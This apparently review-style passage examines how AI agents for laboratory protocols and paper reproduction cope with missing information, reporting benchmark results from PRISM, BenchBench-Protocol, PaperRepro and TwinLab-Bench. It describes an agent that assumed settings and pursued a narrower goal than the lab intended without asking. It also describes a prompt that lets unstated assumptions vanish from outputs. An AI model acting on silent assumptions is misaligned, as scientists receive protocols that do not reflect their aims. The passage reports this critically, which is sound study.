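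Extra background knowledge didn't solve the problem. In a small test, adding both textbook material and worked examples from other protocols raised the score for listing DNA pieces from 0.826 to 0.877, but the average workflow scores fell slightly. In another test, an agent wrote its own rules as it worked through 58 training protocols. It finished with lower scores on all four measures than it started with, and the team linked some of its rules to missing intermediate molecules.

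Changing the model affected results more on average than changing the agent software, but the gap was statistically clear only for the intermediate molecules. In the BioMARS 2.0 tests, the software mattered more than the model. A likely reason is that Poon and colleagues compared general-purpose coding software, while BioMARS 2.0 adds its own steps for choosing a source and checking the protocol against that source.

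### Leaving the gap visible

PRISM, which planned qPCR experiments with one agent or several, has an explicit rule for missing facts. According to the *Supplementary Information for PRISM* (2026), one prompt requires the web-search agent to write "Not specified by vendor" when the manufacturer's instructions omit a fact, and forbids it from inventing temperatures or times for the copying cycles.

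Later stages also have to preserve any note that information is missing. If the manufacturer does not name a channel for the fluorescence reading, PRISM's planner must state this in the final protocol. The planner's prompt has no similar instruction for a missing volume and requires a complete protocol, so the note about a missing volume could be lost when one agent passes its work to the next.

The single-agent prompt for Cell Painting, the longer staining procedure, instructs the model to recall or infer the details of the staining kit and to fill gaps with "realistic but clearly stated assumptions". But it also instructs the model to output only the final protocol, in a format with no section for assumptions.

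This also weakens one of PRISM's results. The multi-agent version produced a more complete Cell Painting protocol, but its first agent was told to look up the kit online, while the single agent was told to work from recall and inference. Some of the advantage may have come from having a source rather than from dividing the work. The prompts don't show how often the models followed these instructions.

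### Assuming instead of asking

*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, May 2026) describes an agent that turns plain-language requests into protocols for automated laboratories. The agent can see which devices and operations the laboratory has. It can also ask the scientist up to ten questions, each with suggested answers and space for a different one, and it decides when to ask.

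The agent's main source of error was making assumptions instead of asking. In a protocol for weighing a vial, it assumed that the balance did not need zeroing. In another test, the user asked for a series of crystallisation experiments without stating the goal. The agent's first attempt aimed only for a high yield, whereas the original laboratory also wanted purity and the removal of impurities. The agent also varied the shaking speed, which the laboratory had kept constant. When the team tested the agent with the question tool, it asked about the missing goals.

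Software checks are little help with such assumptions, because an experiment with the wrong goal can still use real devices and permitted settings.

The agent produced a correct protocol at the first attempt in 63 of 65 trials (97%), all in a simulated colour-mixing laboratory. This is a good result for ordering operations but weak evidence about missing values, because the scoring method apparently allowed some assumptions. All ten protocols for mixing cyan and magenta into purple counted as correct, although the request gave no volumes. So did all ten trials of the weighing task, which Angelopoulos and colleagues use as an example of a wrong assumption.

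BioProAgent's protocols also got worse without its clarifying questions, although the AutoLabs tests suggest that vague answers can be worse than none.

### A test that allows no questions

In many benchmarks, the agent cannot ask anyone for missing information. *BenchBench-Protocol*, released in August 2026, is one of these, although its tasks come from real laboratory work. Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had adapted for their own experiments. It turned the differences into 149 questions, each about one of 96 published protocols. At least two scientists with doctorates and three years of laboratory experience reviewed each question.

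The largest group, 38 tasks, mainly involves finding what is missing, out of order or unsupported in a plan. Another 35 tasks mainly involve interpreting results, 29 troubleshooting, and only 14 specifying or adapting a procedure. The overall score is therefore a broad measure of laboratory judgment.

An LLM judge gives each criterion a mark s of 0, 1 or 2, and each criterion has a weight w:

score = Σ(w × s) ÷ (2 × Σw)

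For example, an answer that earns full marks on a criterion with weight 3 and none on a criterion with weight 1 scores 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. Each model answered every question ten times. The table gives the average score and the score for the best of the ten answers:

| Model | Average answer (%) | Best of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7 | 62.8 |
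| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1 | 47.6 |

The second column is an upper limit, because identifying the best answer requires the marking scheme. A scientist with ten different suggestions for an incubation step would still have to decide which to trust.

Exact scores also depend on the judge. GPT-5.6 Terra marked all the answers, including its own. When Claude Opus 5 re-marked a sample of 20 tasks, the average score rose by 5.7 points and Claude Opus 5's own score rose by 10.6. Claude Opus 5 came first with either judge, so the ranking at the top is fairly secure.

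The low scores are harder to interpret because the model had no way to ask for information that a scientist adapting a protocol would know, such as which reagents are in the freezer, which instruments are free and what happened last time. The developers acknowledge that clarifying questions might improve the results. They did not test people on the tasks, so it is unclear how well an experienced scientist would do with the same limited information.

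### Unwritten knowledge in computational papers

Some missing information is common knowledge among specialists. In March 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, studied this problem for agents that write code to reproduce machine-learning papers. They borrow three categories from the sociologist Harry Collins:

- **Relational knowledge:** Authors leave out details because they expect readers to know earlier work.
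- **Somatic knowledge:** Practitioners learn it through experience. In this study, it means whatever an agent can discover only by running the code.
- **Collective knowledge:** It consists of a field's shared habits, which become clear only from comparing many projects.

The definition is precise. Let R₀ be the paper alone. R₁ adds related papers and their code, R₂ adds the results of running the new code, and R₃ adds code and results from across the field. If φ is a decision needed to reproduce the paper, and ⊢ means that the agent can work it out from the material on the left, the unwritten knowledge is:

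K = {φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ}

The definition excludes any setting that the agent cannot work out even from R₃. The study therefore covers only details that are absent from the paper but recoverable elsewhere.

The team tested its own system, PaperRepro, and several others on 40 papers, using Claude Opus 4.5 for all of them. The performance gap is the percentage difference between the results of the generated code and those of the original code. Code that does not run has a gap of 100%. These are averages over ten types of task:

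| System | Approach | Performance gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Reasons and acts in a loop | 79.6 |
| Paper2Code | Plans and analyses before writing code | 57.9 |
| AutoReproduce | Retrieves text and code from cited papers, and tests its code | 34.7 |
| PaperRepro | Adapts related code, runs and revises it, and uses lessons from other papers | 10.0 |

This evaluation uses the same backbone model throughout, so it comes closer than the laboratory studies to comparing the three designs. Retrieval did best among the existing systems, which makes sense when the missing details are in related code. But AutoReproduce also tests its code, so the evaluation does not isolate the effect of retrieval.

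Feedback from running the code was the most important part of PaperRepro. Without it, the gap rose from 10.8% to 49.6% for recommendation systems and from 9.9% to 52.3% for time-series analysis. However, PaperRepro compared each run with the results reported in the paper, and a scientist planning a new experiment has no published result to match.

Relational knowledge probably carries over to bench work better than the other categories, since methods sections often refer to earlier papers for a procedure. But those papers may be as incomplete as the ones in the cancer replication project, and they have no working code to inspect.

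The finding about running code applies much less well to bench experiments, because a failed experiment is harder to repeat than a program and gives fewer clues to what went wrong. Nothing in the study corresponds to manual skill, either. Collective habits might suggest a usual incubation time, but a laboratory may have a good reason to use an unusual one.

### A laboratory's own written knowledge

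Another approach is to give agents a laboratory's internal information. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Oxford-led project that did this for a quantum processor. Such processors need frequent recalibration because the best settings for their qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, drift over time.

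The scientists documented the background, parameters and code for each available experiment. They also wrote out longer procedures and explained how to tell a good result from a bad one, with example plots. One agent divides a procedure into stages, each with a rule for choosing the next step based on the result. This is a form of plan-and-execute in which the plan allows for different outcomes.

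In a test with 80 instructions, the system using GPT-4o chose the right experiment and wrote suitable code 97% of the time, outperforming standard RAG. It also did well on the real processor. During one calibration, a measurement contained too few oscillations to estimate a frequency, so the system repeated it for longer. It had been told what an adequate plot looks like, the kind of criterion that written protocols often omit.

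For a harder search, the scientists wrote down their rules of thumb for changing the settings after a success or failure. The agents then found a combination of settings that worked for a pair of qubits, in a three-hour run limited to 100 experiments. This supports the earlier suggestion that some knowledge described as tacit just hasn't been written down.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tidy code and well-organised documents, which many laboratories lack. They compare the effort of setting it up to preparing manuals for new doctoral students. A failed calibration also does little harm to their equipment, and the agents can try again.

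### Values that only an experiment can supply

Written knowledge doesn't help when the laboratory doesn't yet know the answer. The main tests in *TwinLab-Bench*, published in November 2026, cover this situation. Each of the 52 tasks begins at a point in a real project when the laboratory had a problem or an untested conclusion. The agent receives the notebooks and data from before that point and designs experiments within a budget. A simulated laboratory, built from the project's full records, returns the results. An LLM judge then compares the agent's report with what the real laboratory later found.

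Wan and Zhu tested how far agents could get without experiments by setting the budget to zero on the 33 tasks whose initial documents lacked the decisive data. Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor DeepSeek-flash passed any of them. With the normal budget, DeepSeek-flash passed six, and at least one of the agents tested passed 28.

The figure of 28 counts successes from many agents, so it overstates what any one of them could do. A fairer comparison is Opus 5.5 alone, which failed 16 of the 33 tasks that need experiments when it had the normal budget, implying that it passed about half. It passed none when it had to rely on documents and reasoning.

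The scoring explains part of the result, because a correct guess could still fail criteria that require evidence from the agent's own experiments. But correct guesses were rare. In a separate test without data or tools, Opus 5.5 worked out the answer to only two of the 52 tasks.

Agents that could run experiments did not always test the right thing. Opus 5.5 failed most often because it accepted an explanation without running an experiment that could rule it out. In one task, a sugar measurement on oyster tissue came out about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and concluded that they were not the cause, but it never tested the 1-microlitre transfer used in the measurement. The written volume was correct, but the transfer delivered only about 70% of the sample, and this was the information Opus 5.5 was missing.

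Eight of Opus 5.5's failed runs had used at least 90% of the budget. When the team repeated those eight with twice the budget, two passed.

Opus 5.5 also wrote a plan before each run, so the team could check whether gaps in the plan mattered later. Decisions that the plan stated in full earned 87% of the available marks, and those it did not mention earned 62%. The agent could evidently make up for many omissions once results came in, which an executor with a fixed plan could not do.
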